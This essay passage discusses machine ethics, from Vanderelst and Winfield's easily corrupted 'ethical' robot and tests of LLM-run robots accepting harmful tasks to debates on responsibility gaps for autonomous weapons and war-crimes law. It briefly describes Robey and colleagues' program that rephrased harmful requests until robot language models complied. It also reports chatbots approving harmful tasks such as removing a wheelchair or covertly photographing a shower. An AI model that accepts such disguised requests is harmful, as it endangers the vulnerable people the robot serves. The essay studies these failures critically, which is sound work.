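In a later experiment, reported in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield showed that such a robot is easy to corrupt. They imagine a woman playing a shell game against a swindler. A robot called Walter can see which cup hides the ball and helps her by pointing to it. In the laboratory, they used two humanoid robots, 60 cm tall, and two spots on the floor that served as buttons. One robot played the human, who didn't know which button was correct, and the other played Walter.

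The ethical Walter did nothing if the "human" was heading for the correct button, and waved its arms towards that button if she wasn't. After a change to one line of code, Walter went to the correct button itself to collect the reward, sometimes blocking her way. After another change to the same line, it pointed her to the wrong button whenever she was about to choose the correct one.

In the 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield give the formula. Walter predicts where each player will end up and scores the result by the player's distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button:

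*q* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The human's score is about 0.08 if she ends up on the wrong button, where *d* is 0, and almost 1 if she ends up a metre away from it. The ethical Walter chooses the action that gives her the highest score. The competitive Walter uses its own score instead of hers. The aggressive Walter puts a minus sign in front of her score, and since −0.08 is higher than −1, it sends her to the wrong button.

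Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is hardly surprising, since any program that can find the best outcome for someone can also find the worst. But the change is easy to make, and to help someone well, a robot has to know what she wants and whose advice she trusts. They mention a manufacturer who might exploit vulnerable customers, a user or engineer who chooses the wrong settings, and a hacker who changes the ethics of a whole fleet of driverless cars at once.

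Their conclusion became more pessimistic between the two versions of the paper, although the experiment was the same. In 2016 they still advocated ethical robots, provided that laws prevented their misuse. By 2018 they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into any real robot that people's safety depends on.

Their argument applies more to some designs than to others. The proportionality step in Arkin's governor searches for the release point with the lowest estimate of deaths and damage, and reversing that comparison would make it search for the highest. Removing a prohibition does less damage, because the drone is then only as dangerous as one that never had it. Changing the scores could not make the Andersons' robot hold someone down unless someone also added that to its list of actions. A veto over a short list of actions therefore does less harm when it goes wrong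 than a search for the best outcome, though it also does less good when it works.

Vanderelst and Winfield also discuss making a robot check its ethical rules with a secure server. In the preprint, a robot that failed the check would shut down, but in the published paper it would keep running without its ethical rules. Shutting down is better for a weapon. A care robot might be lifting somebody out of the bath, so it should put that person down before it shuts down.

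### Robots that take orders in plain language

Arkin, the Andersons and Winfield each knew in advance which actions their machines would have to evaluate. But a robot run by a language model may get any request its user can put into words. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested whether such models would refuse harmful requests.

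The researchers used four chatbots available in December 2023: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and HuggingChat running Meta's Llama 2. They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and a camera, and asked it to rate a list of tasks as acceptable or unacceptable and as feasible or impossible. Some tasks were ordinary chores, such as making coffee, and 31 were harmful. The test involved no actual robot, and each chatbot rated the list once in each of two versions of the test.

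HuggingChat accepted ten of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or walking stick, without permission. Azeem and colleagues quote wheelchair users who say that breaking their wheelchair is like breaking their legs.

The chatbots probably allowed moving the walking frame into the corner because it looks like tidying up. But if the old woman can't walk without her frame, moving it keeps her in as effectively as a robot standing in the doorway. The relatives who took away Louis's sticks in the focus-group scenario could have asked a robot to do it.

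The chatbots were much better at recognising the name of a wrong than a description of it. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. This is a serious weakness in a robot, since people who want it to do something wrong will rarely name the wrong. For example, a daughter who wanted a robot to confine her mother would ask it to keep her mother's walking frame out of the way until she got home.

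Asking the chatbots to consider whether a task was acceptable seems to have helped. When they rated only the tasks' difficulty, they got about a fifth of all the tasks wrong, approving harmful ones or turning down harmless ones. When they also had to rate acceptability, they got about an eighth wrong.

Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it fails even once, as engineers would ground a new aircraft after one critical part had failed. That is a reasonable standard for using a robot in people's homes, but it doesn't distinguish a model that fails once from one that fails ten times. They also admit that the right answer can depend on the setting. One of their tasks was to bring somebody a photo, promise them safety in return for $200, and come back with the money, which sounds like blackmail in an office but might be a sale in a gallery.

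Much more capable models have replaced these three-year-old chatbots, so the counts are no guide to how often a robot would accept such a task today. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in March 2025 with the company's Gemini Robotics models, tests newer models on similar questions. The questions are based on hospital injury records and images of everyday scenes, and are about which actions would be dangerous or undesirable. Pierre Sermanet and colleagues, who built the benchmark, also had models write "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language for a robot to follow. With the best of these, a model's answers matched people's judgments 84.3% of the time, which was better than with no constitution or with those written by people.

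At that rate, about one answer in six was still wrong. A robot's error rate across all its tasks could be lower, because most tasks in a home raise no such question. The result suggests that written rules help a model that already understands ordinary situations, which neither Arkin's governor nor EthEl could understand. In September 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5, which the company said would think about safety before acting, along with an expanded version of the benchmark.

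A benchmark mostly measures what a model does when nobody is trying to trick it. In 2024, Alexander Robey and colleagues wrote a program that rephrased harmful requests until a robot's language model accepted them. They tried it on three systems, including a robot dog that anyone could buy, and its success rate was often 100%. A check outside the model that compares each action the robot is about to take with a list of forbidden actions would be harder to bypass this way, because it doesn't depend on how the request was worded.

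*The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* (Bioethics Today) suggests combining language models with simulations of the patient's surroundings so that a care robot can predict what she needs, for instance if she stops responding in an emergency. This is close to Winfield's consequence engine, but with far more knowledge of the world. It would improve the robot's predictions, but the robot would still need a way to determine when a correct prediction of harm doesn't entitle it to interfere.

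Some designers avoid the problem by building a machine that lacks the ability to perform the impermissible act. ElliQ, a talking companion robot that looks like a desk lamp, sits on a table, so it can't block a door. It keeps track of its user's medicines and can notify a caregiver if she feels unwell. But according to *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026), it can't access her financial data even if somebody asks it to. A relative therefore couldn't use ElliQ to misuse her savings.

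### Moral machines, or machines kept out of trouble

The philosophers Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan argue in *Making Moral Machines* (2021) that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents, as long as people do so responsibly. They think that as robots become more involved in people's social lives, the robots will need moral skills. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz makes a similar argument in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017). He says that robots will face morally difficult situations whether or not their designers planned for them, and that a robot that can't represent moral rules can't reason about what to do when two of them conflict.

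Scheutz also proposed with Gordon Briggs in 2015 that a robot should check an order before obeying it. The robot would check whether it knows how to carry out the order, whether it is able to, whether the order fits its other goals, whether the speaker is entitled to give it, and whether obeying would break a rule. In their demonstration, a small robot on a table refused to walk forward because it had detected the edge. When the person giving the order promised to catch it, it walked.

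The robot was right to change its decision, because the promise removed the danger. A robot that never accepted such explanations would be useless, and it would be oppressive at the blocked door, where the woman's "I know about the ice" is the same kind of explanation. But the robot on the table could not know whether the person would catch it. A robot that accepts explanations can also be deceived by false ones, and the programs that trick language models exploit this weakness.

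Amanda Sharkey draws the opposite conclusion in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*. She finds that robots described as ethical work only in very limited settings, and that much of what they do is better described as safety. She sees some benefit in trying to improve them, but thinks it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. Vanderelst and Winfield's later doubts support a similar conclusion, though their concern is corruption rather than competence.

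The value of a governor depends largely on whether the machine can be kept away from hard cases. An army can choose not to send an autonomous weapon into a city. If it keeps the weapon away from civilians, the hardest questions about proportionality rarely arise, and a governor is a useful second safeguard. If it sends the weapon into a city because the weapon has a governor, the governor may do more harm than good. Formosa and Ryan could fairly reply that this is a reason to restrict the army, not to leave out the governor. But commanders under pressure will be tempted to treat the safeguard as permission, and Vanderelst and Winfield worry about the same false sense of security.

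A home is different because a robot can face a morally difficult situation there without being sent into one. A robot bought to vacuum may find a woman lying on the floor. Scheutz is right that its designers can't prevent this, but they can program it to stop, ask whether she is all right, and call someone if she doesn't answer. The robot doesn't need much ethics to follow this fixed rule, which is enough because calling for help is nearly always right and a mistaken call does little harm.

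Lifting is harder to handle in this way. Suppose a robot has raised the woman halfway out of bed when she says "stop". If it freezes, it leaves her hanging in the air, and if it lets go, she falls. It can't wait for a nurse to decide. Designers could avoid the situation only by not letting robots lift people, which would leave some patients in bed until a carer came. Otherwise, they have to give the robot some way of telling whether she wants to go back down, is in pain, or only wants to move her arm first. This ability is a small part of the moral skill that Formosa and Ryan have in mind, and a robot can have it without the power to decide whether she should get up.

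## Can a wrongful harm leave nobody to blame?

A machine may cause terrible harm that nobody intended, whatever safeguards engineers build into it. In the case of the destroyed city, the commander wanted to hit radar stations, and the manufacturer wanted to sell a weapon that could find them. Some philosophers think nobody may deserve blame for the deaths in such a case, and that this alone makes it wrong to use the weapon.

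### Machines that learn on the job

The debate began in 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that people can't fairly be held responsible for machines that change their own rules. To be responsible for something, a person must have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A maker passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. A man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the responsibility lies with its maker.

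Sometimes neither the operator nor the programmer is responsible. In one example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, and each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias thinks nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost. Suppose instead that the vehicle steers itself and learns from its own pictures which kinds of ground are easy to cross. If it drives into a hole, the technician didn't send it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that what the vehicle learned on Mars led it into the hole.

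Another of Matthias's examples, closer to a care robot, is a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power and then gallops into a small child. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so Matthias treats them as part of how it works, not as a product flaw. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that they create a responsibility gap.

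The argument moves too quickly from "nobody could predict this event" to "nobody is responsible for it". The owner of a real dog may know that it bites without being able to predict whom it will bite. Matthias replies that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, doesn't rule out errors and so can't settle who is responsible for one. But people often deserve blame because they knew the statistics and took the risk anyway. Parents who let a heavy robot experiment with running near a toddler can deserve blame even if they didn't foresee the gallop.

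### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't mistaken them for fighters. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that it wants revenge for the robots they destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

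1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon decides.
3. Neither can the commander.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

In support of the first premise, Sparrow says that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin. The relatives of those killed are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. Accidents happen in every war, so Sparrow objects only to weapons that by their nature typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

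If the programmers warn the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the army uses it anyway, the army takes on the risk. If the weapon learns, its choices may depend more on its experience than on its original program. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do once they have left home.

A commander who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will go astray, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks the same is true of the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. But a more autonomous weapon would really choose its own targets, and the orders it was given would influence the choice without determining it. Requiring a person to approve each attack may not settle who is responsible. A fighter pilot, for example, may have to rely on software that marks other aircraft as friend or foe, and then it is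 unclear who is responsible for the marking.

Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if it would be a fit target for punishment, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or give it electric shocks, but a victim's family would not be satisfied to hear that the robot was "suffering" from friction in its gears. If a robot could suffer as people do, its death would matter as much as a soldier's, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it.

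Child soldiers are the closest human comparison to autonomous weapons. They decide for themselves whom to shoot, so their officers don't fully control them, but they are too young to be held responsible. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will also act without full human control and be unable to bear responsibility. An army could declare the commander responsible, but that would be unfair to the commander. It would also be unfair to the people killed if the army declared nobody responsible.

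This comparison seems to count against the third premise. If an officer gives a ten-year-old a rifle and the boy shoots a villager, most people would blame the officer for the death. The officer can't excuse himself by saying he had no control over the boy, because he did wrong by arming someone he couldn't control.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the middle region doesn't exist, because it makes no sense to say that a weapon really decides but can't be responsible for its decisions. On this view, the weapon is either an agent that can answer for itself or something that carries out what many people have decided, as an institution does. This reply is hard to accept because children do decide things for which nobody would hold them fully responsible.

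### Must someone answer for every death?

Stephen Kershnar rejects the first premise. He argues that a woman who is about to die of natural causes may still use force to defend other people, even though nobody could hold her to account for a mistake. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that she can deserve blame even if she is dead. That is surely right, since a murder whose culprit has died still differs from a death that has no culprit.

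Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject the premise in another way, by treating autonomous weapons like any other engineered product. They think an army may use these weapons if the weapons endanger civilians less than a human army would and the risk is as low as the technology allows. If engineers properly design a bridge to withstand the worst rain in 500 years, and the worst rain in 1,000 years brings it down, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

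The Gradient objects that a battalion of unusually well-trained soldiers could also meet both conditions. If one of them murdered a prisoner, she would still deserve blame, however low the battalion's average risk was. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't rule out blame when fighters can choose to exceed their orders. But The Gradient accepts the conditions for today's weapons and those armies are likely to get soon, so its objection applies only to machines much more sophisticated than the one that destroyed the city.

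Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. When a machine causes harm, either the harm is blameless, so no blame is missing, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real danger is a "control gap", where a machine controls its own behaviour less well than it morally should and so poses an unacceptable risk. An advantage of this view is that inspectors can look for a control gap before anyone dies, since a weapon that can't tell a block of flats from a barracks already has one when it leaves the factory.

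The first premise is more plausible in a weaker form. The dead are owed an investigation, and someone has to take responsibility for the decision to use the weapon. But the dead aren't owed a guilty person if there isn't one. Sparrow's wording partly allows for this, because he requires that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible".

### Blaming the people who released the machine

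The most common reply to Sparrow is that someone was usually at fault for releasing the machine. People are reckless if they know of an unjustified risk and take it, and negligent if they don't know of the risk but should. They can be either without foreseeing exactly what will go wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers test a weapon's software on 200 simulated regions that contain towns, and it never mistakes a town for a military target. If its true failure rate were 1.5% per region, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 200 tests. At that rate, an army that used it in 20 such regions would have a 26% chance of destroying at least one town. A commander who knows how little the tests prove can't call such a disaster unforeseeable, even though nobody could say which town the weapon would destroy.

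Wood and Rebera similarly say that using an opaque system can be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability may be dangerous. If the system only advises a guard, the guard can look at the video and see that the man it flagged as a threat is unarmed. If the same software controls a weapon that is out of contact, nobody can correct the mistake. So the less predictable a weapon is, the harder it is to excuse releasing it over a city.

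A negligent commander deserves much less blame than one who meant to kill everybody, and some people will feel that this is too little for a destroyed city. But a signalman who falls asleep and causes a train crash also deserves little blame compared with the number of dead, and we don't usually say that the crash has left a responsibility gap.

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, tries to narrow the gap without showing that anyone was careless. The central example is a fully automatic car factory that starts when a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio argues that they didn't decide to do this, because they were only executing a program that somebody started. Unlike a person woken by an alarm clock, who can stay in bed, the factory can't refuse to start. The commander of an autonomous weapon could have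 left it switched off, and could foresee that it might make errors. Calderonio concludes that pressing the button is the last human choice that contributed to the resulting deaths, and that the commander can be blamed for it.

This shows that the commander could have prevented the deaths, but not that pressing the button was wrong. A bus driver also makes the last human choice when she turns the key, and if a well-maintained brake fails, nobody blames her for setting off. The argument works only if the risk was also too high, which makes it the argument from recklessness or negligence again.

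Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that an officer who takes command of an autonomous weapon should first agree to bear the blame and punishment for whatever it does. It is doubtful that people can take on guilt by agreement, as they can take on debts. A father who offers to go to prison for his son's crime, for example, does not become guilty of it.

In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Maximilian Kiener asks whether people could take responsibility for such harm by saying so, as they give permission by consenting. Kiener thinks people cannot make themselves liable to blame or punishment this way, but can make themselves answerable, before or after the harm. An answerable commander owes the survivors an explanation and a hearing. This would give the relatives in the city much of what Sparrow thinks they are entitled to, without pretending that an innocent officer is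 guilty.

In later work, Kiener argues that when AI causes harm, there is an abundance of responsibility, not a lack of it, and the hard part is dealing with so many responsible people. Kiener draws partly on criminal law, which sometimes makes the accused prove a defence. Similarly, the commander, the officer who bought the weapon and the head of testing could each have to show that they had taken enough care. That seems fair to people who chose to work with something so dangerous, as long as those who can't show it have a duty to answer for the harm rather than being sent straight to prison.

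*Uncovering the gap* also argues that the problem may not be peculiar to AI, because the gap comes down either to the old problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say what each is responsible for, or to the question of whether a group can itself be responsible. The destroyed city looks mostly like a problem of many hands, in which several people each did something slightly wrong and only the combination was catastrophic. One person may have labelled the training images in a hurry, another may have left cities out of the tests to meet a deadline, and a third may not have read the warnings.

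### Missing culprits and missing explanations

Some of this disagreement arises because "responsibility" covers several things. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps, which might look like this in the destroyed city:

- There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame or punishment for the deaths.
- There is a moral accountability gap if the people involved can't explain to the survivors, or even to themselves, why it happened.
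- There is a public accountability gap if officials can't explain it to parliament and the public.
- There is an active responsibility gap if the people who should prevent such harms don't recognise this as their job, for instance because the engineers expect the commander to check the targets and the commander expects the engineers to have done it.

The argument has mostly been about the first of these. The other three can exist even when somebody is clearly to blame. The woman at the blocked door may know that the manufacturer is at fault and still have nobody who can tell her why the robot classified that day as too dangerous. Records of what the machine detected, and a named person who has to explain them, would help.

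Semler's distinction between agents whose actions can be wrong and agents who can also deserve blame helps to identify genuine gaps. A gap is clearest when an agent does something wrong without being responsible for it and no one else is at fault. Lennie's killing of the woman in Steinbeck's novel would be such a case if nobody had carelessly left him near her. The weapon that destroyed the city isn't an agent even in Lennie's limited sense, so it can't produce this kind of gap, but an AI agent that had moral concepts and acted intentionally could.

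Oimann and Tollon (2024) think that people in this debate often misunderstand each other because they hold different views of what responsibility is. If responsibility depends on how much control a person had, declaring the commander responsible can't make it true. If it depends more on how people hold one another to account, they could close some responsibility gaps by changing their practices. The second view fits answerability fairly well, since an institution can give someone the duty to explain. It fits guilt badly, because the father in prison is innocent even if everyone treats him as guilty.

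### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that some gaps are unavoidable. They consider groups of people and AI agents who produce an outcome together, and require any division of responsibility to meet four conditions:

- Only those who had some causal effect on the outcome get a share.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome given what they did and knew.
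- At least one share is larger than some fixed minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

They also assume that each AI agent behaves partly as its human supervisor would and partly according to its own policy. They assume that an agent can foresee an outcome to some extent if and only if it affects that outcome, and that when the members of a group keep reacting to one another, their behaviour settles into one stable pattern.

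The difficulty arises in loops. For example, a doctor corrects a diagnostic program, which affects the advice of a treatment program, which affects what the doctor does next. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions, how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest result for any AI agent in the loop. Certain outcomes depend on the loop as a whole, and nobody in it can foresee those with a probability above 1 − Λ. So if the loop has *n* members, the shares can add up to at most:

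*n* × (1 − Λ)

If the members' shares can't add up to 1, which happens when the autonomy score Λ is above 1 − 1/*n*, some of the responsibility belongs to nobody. With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. In one invented example, a hospital's programs score only 0.175, well below the threshold. A trading firm's programs score 0.62, just below it. If their score rises to 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. An oversight board couldn't assign that remainder unless it also made the programs less autonomous.

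The second condition is far too strong. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. Under the second condition, his share of the responsibility can't exceed one sixth, because that was the chance that she would die. If she does die, nobody is responsible for the other five sixths, although no AI was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a fair division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that everyone's probabilities add up to at least 1, and here the total is only one sixth. The sensible conclusion is that he is fully responsible and the second condition is false.

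The fourth condition is doubtful too, because it rules out pure accidents, such as the loss of the first Mars vehicle. The model also allows AI agents to hold shares of responsibility, so a division that met all four conditions could give a diagnostic program much of the responsibility for a patient's death. That is unlikely to satisfy Sparrow or the patient's family.

The theorem doesn't apply to the destroyed city in any case. The commander had no contact with the weapon after launching it, so there was no loop. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, such one-way arrangements never have this problem, however autonomous the machine is. That is odd, since a weapon that nobody can correct after launch is exactly what worries most critics. They do usefully suggest assigning responsibility to groups when dividing it between individuals fails.

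### Four versions of the destroyed city

The city might have been destroyed because the commander ordered it, a part failed, the weapon learned something nobody expected, or someone hacked it. The table applies three of the views to these four cases and to the blocked door, although the original papers don't discuss all of them.

| Case | Sparrow | Fault in releasing the machine | Calderonio |
|---|---|---|---|
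| The commander ordered it | The commander | The commander | The commander |
| A part failed | Usually the commander, as with a stray shell | Whoever was careless in making, maintaining or using it, if anyone was | The commander |
| The weapon learned it | Nobody, if the weapon was autonomous enough | Whoever released it without adequate tests | The commander |
| Someone hacked it | The hacker | The hacker, and anyone who neglected its security | The hacker and perhaps the commander |
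| The robot blocked the door | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Whoever switched the robot on |

If the commander told the autonomous weapon to treat the whole city as a target, he is as much to blame as if he had ordered bombers to attack it.

Suppose instead that a memory chip failed and the weapon lost the boundaries of its target area. If the manufacturer skipped the usual checks on the chip, the manufacturer is to blame. If everyone took proper care, the failure might be an accident like the loss of the first Mars vehicle. But proper care for a weapon that can destroy a city has to include a second safeguard, such as a limit on how much it can attack before it stops. So if one faulty chip was enough to cause the harm, somebody probably failed to take proper care.

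In the third version, the weapon has learned on earlier missions in empty country that buildings with aerials on their roofs usually contain radar crews. In the city, nearly every block of flats has aerials. Nobody taught the weapon this rule or knew that it had learned it. Matthias and Sparrow have this kind of case in mind. But even here, the commander sent a weapon whose experience came entirely from empty country into a city full of people, and any competent engineer could have warned that what it had learned might not apply there. There would be a true gap only if the army had tested the weapon thoroughly in cities, kept it from learning anything unchecked and limited its firepower, and it had still destroyed the city. That is possible, but it is very different from the case described.

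If someone hacked the weapon, the hacker is to blame for the deaths, even if investigators never find out who it was. The manufacturer may also deserve some blame if it left the weapon easy to hack.

The blocked door doesn't leave a culpability gap, since the robot did what someone at the manufacturer had decided it should do. The start-button argument implies that if the woman turned the robot on that morning, she was responsible for her own confinement, because hers was the last human choice before it blocked her way. Nobody should accept that, and this is another reason to look for fault instead of the last person to press a button.

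Suppose, though, that the robot learns. After she stumbles twice in November, it lowers the level of risk at which it closes the door, and by January it never lets her out. The manufacturer chose to let the robot restrict her more and more without anyone's approval, although it didn't choose that level of risk. The manufacturer could have set a limit or made the robot ask her before each change. The daughter may also deserve some blame if she knew in December and did nothing.

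### Could an army punish the robot?

The Gradient rejects Sparrow's fourth premise and argues that a future robot could deserve punishment. In its view, people are too unpredictable for fixed rules, so a useful military robot would have to learn from its mistakes, and an important way to learn about moral mistakes is to be blamed for them. Engineers would therefore give the robot "machine guilt". This internal state would represent what the robot did wrong and how serious it was, and would make it change its behaviour, without the robot having to feel anything.

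On this view, such a robot would deserve blame within the area it was built for. People blame wrongdoers to tell them that they acted wrongly and to get them to acknowledge it, and this robot could understand the message, admit its fault and change. The Gradient concedes that a being that can't be harmed may not be punishable in the strict sense. But an army could disable or destroy the robot in a way that expressed condemnation. If people punish to educate, deter or condemn, this would serve the same purposes. If they only want to make someone suffer, The Gradient calls that a bad reason to punish humans too.

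A robot that could really understand why the killing was wrong might be an appropriate target for blame, but punishing it would still achieve very little. Destroying a robot doesn't educate it, and if engineers want it to behave differently, they can change its software. The Gradient concedes that they could build it to correct itself as soon as someone tells it what it did wrong. If an army has ten thousand weapons that run the same program, scrapping the one that bombed the prisoners would leave 9,999 that might do the same. Destroying it in a public ceremony could also distract people from the officers who sent it.

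### The retribution gap

The philosopher John Danaher's 2016 argument starts from evidence that people are retributivists by nature, meaning that they want wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it. If a robot kills someone, people will look for a deserving target, but the robot won't seem to be one, and the manufacturer or the programmers may not deserve punishment. Danaher calls this mismatch between the desire to punish and the lack of a deserving target a retribution gap.

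One danger is that people will pick a scapegoat. If a city were destroyed, there would be great pressure to put somebody on trial, and a junior programmer would be an easier target than a general. Danaher also sees an opportunity, because frequent harms by robots might persuade people that retribution is a poor basis for punishment. The Gradient doubts that the gap would be large, since people often treat robots as if they had minds and might be satisfied with punishing the robots. Experiments could help show whether they would be.

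### Whom do people blame?

In a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 40 students each played a game in which they had to find seven objects to win $20. The game was easy enough for everybody to win, but a humanoid robot called Robovie, which an experimenter secretly controlled, insisted that they had found only five. Many argued with it. Afterwards, 65% held the robot accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than a vending machine. A lost prize is a small harm, and people who had just argued with a robot may have been especially inclined to treat it as a person.

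In three survey studies published in 2019, Bertram Malle and colleagues described a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system deciding whether to attack a terrorist compound. Attacking would endanger a child, but calling off the attack would risk a terrorist strike. About 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, but only 51% were comfortable doing so about the drone. Among those who were comfortable, more than 80% said that the attack should go ahead, whether the pilot, the drone or the AI was deciding.

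However, they blamed the pilot and the machines differently depending on the decision. Malle and colleagues think this is because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which can help justify an attack, but don't readily see machines that way. So people may accept the same rules for a machine as for a soldier and still disagree about how much blame each deserves for following or breaking them.

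In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha separated eight kinds of responsibility. Their two online studies had 200 and 194 American participants after attention checks. Each participant read about eight real Florida defendants awaiting trial. An AI program made the bail recommendation or decision for four of them, and a human made it for the other four. Participants rated statements such as "The (agent) should justify their advice" from −3 to 3.

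Participants gave the AI and the humans similar ratings for blame, for causing the outcome and for owing compensation. But they rated the humans at least 0.2 points higher on each of four measures of responsibility for doing the job properly: whether protecting the defendant's rights or preventing new crimes was the agent's task, and whether the agent had the authority, the skills and the duty to do it. Both the humans and the AI got their highest rating for having to justify the decision and their lowest for blame and compensation.

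The studies were about bail, not war, so they don't show that people would be content to blame a machine for destroying a city. Participants didn't rate the court or the company that made the program, so the studies also can't show whether blaming the AI reduces the blame placed on people. And participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general. But the strong demand for reasons fits Kiener's emphasis on answerability, and people may want an explanation more than they want somebody to blame.

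In two studies with 3,559 people, also published in 2021, a different team led by Gabriel Lima found direct evidence of something like Danaher's gap. Participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots for harm, although they didn't think the machines had mental states. They also doubted that punishing them would deter anyone or satisfy the wish for retribution. If these views are typical, punishing the robot would be a poor substitute for punishing a person, contrary to the prediction in The Gradient.

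Minjoo Joo reported in 2024 that people blamed an AI more if they saw it as having a human-like mind, and warned that the AI could become a scapegoat. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite a recent study by Noh finding that ordinary people often treat AI as a moral agent while denying that it is conscious, and that they spread responsibility across the people and machines involved. A manufacturer could exploit this by giving the robot at the door a friendly face and programming it to apologize. The woman may then be angry with the robot instead of the company that wrote its rule.

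### Fewer harms, or harms that someone can put right?

Suppose some gaps are genuine, and a weapon that creates them also kills fewer civilians. Eggert asks how we should choose between a world with more harm where victims can hold somebody to account and a world with less harm where they can't. In the earlier example of 1,000 strikes, human crews killed 20 civilians by mistake and the weapon killed 10. Suppose the crews were to blame for all 20 deaths and nobody was to blame for the 10.

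Eggert thinks that putting wrongs right has value in itself. If both options killed the same number of people, the one where a wrongdoer could apologise, pay compensation and face punishment would be better. But Eggert calls it "fetishistic" to prefer more deaths just so that there is someone to hold responsible. Accountability matters because people's rights matter, and the most important thing about a right not to be killed is that nobody kills you. That seems correct, so a responsibility gap alone can't justify ten extra deaths.

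The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because much of what victims need doesn't require a culprit. Eggert points out that people can owe compensation without being morally responsible, for instance because they caused the harm or benefited from what caused it. An army that chooses the weapon to protect its own soldiers could pay the ten families, investigate each death and publish what it found. It could also change the software, which is often easier than changing the habits of a thousand crews. The families would still have nobody to forgive or punish, which for some would be a serious loss, though not one that could outweigh ten lives.

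The ten people the weapon kills may not be among the twenty the crews would have killed. Eggert raises this problem about driverless cars, which may save people drunk drivers would have killed but kill bystanders who would otherwise have been safe. A farmer's widow might truthfully say that her husband would be alive if the army had kept its crews. The army could answer that, before he was killed, using the weapon had halved the risk to everyone in the area, including him. That is a good answer if it's true, and the army should have to give it to her in person, with the evidence.

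But the two aims also depend on each other. Fear of blame helps make commanders careful about when to attack. If they knew nobody would answer for the weapon's mistakes, they might use it three times as often. It would still kill 10 civilians per 1,000 strikes, but 3,000 strikes would kill 30, more than the crews killed. An army that wants to defend the weapon as less harmful therefore has to keep someone answerable for each decision to launch it.

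## What do operators, makers and states answer for in law?

After a wartime killing, a court can convict the person who ordered or carried out the attack, or a superior who failed to stop a subordinate's crime. A court can also hold a state responsible for breaking international law. To convict a person, a court has to consider what they intended, knew or should have known, but a state's responsibility usually doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

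### What a commander must have known

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. As a rule, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges read "in the ordinary course of events" as near certainty.

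The commander in the destroyed city had neither state of mind. In the earlier illustration, an army that used a weapon in 20 regions ran a 26% risk of destroying at least one town. A commander who knew that and kept using the weapon would be extremely reckless, but a 26% risk is far from certainty, so the ICC would probably have to acquit.

Other courts have accepted less. Additional Protocol I lists attacks that are grave breaches if someone commits them "wilfully". In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the case of a general who had besieged Sarajevo, held that this word covers recklessness but not negligence. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, finds that international tribunals treat recklessness as enough for a war crime only in specific, limited conditions. Whether a launch is a crime could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

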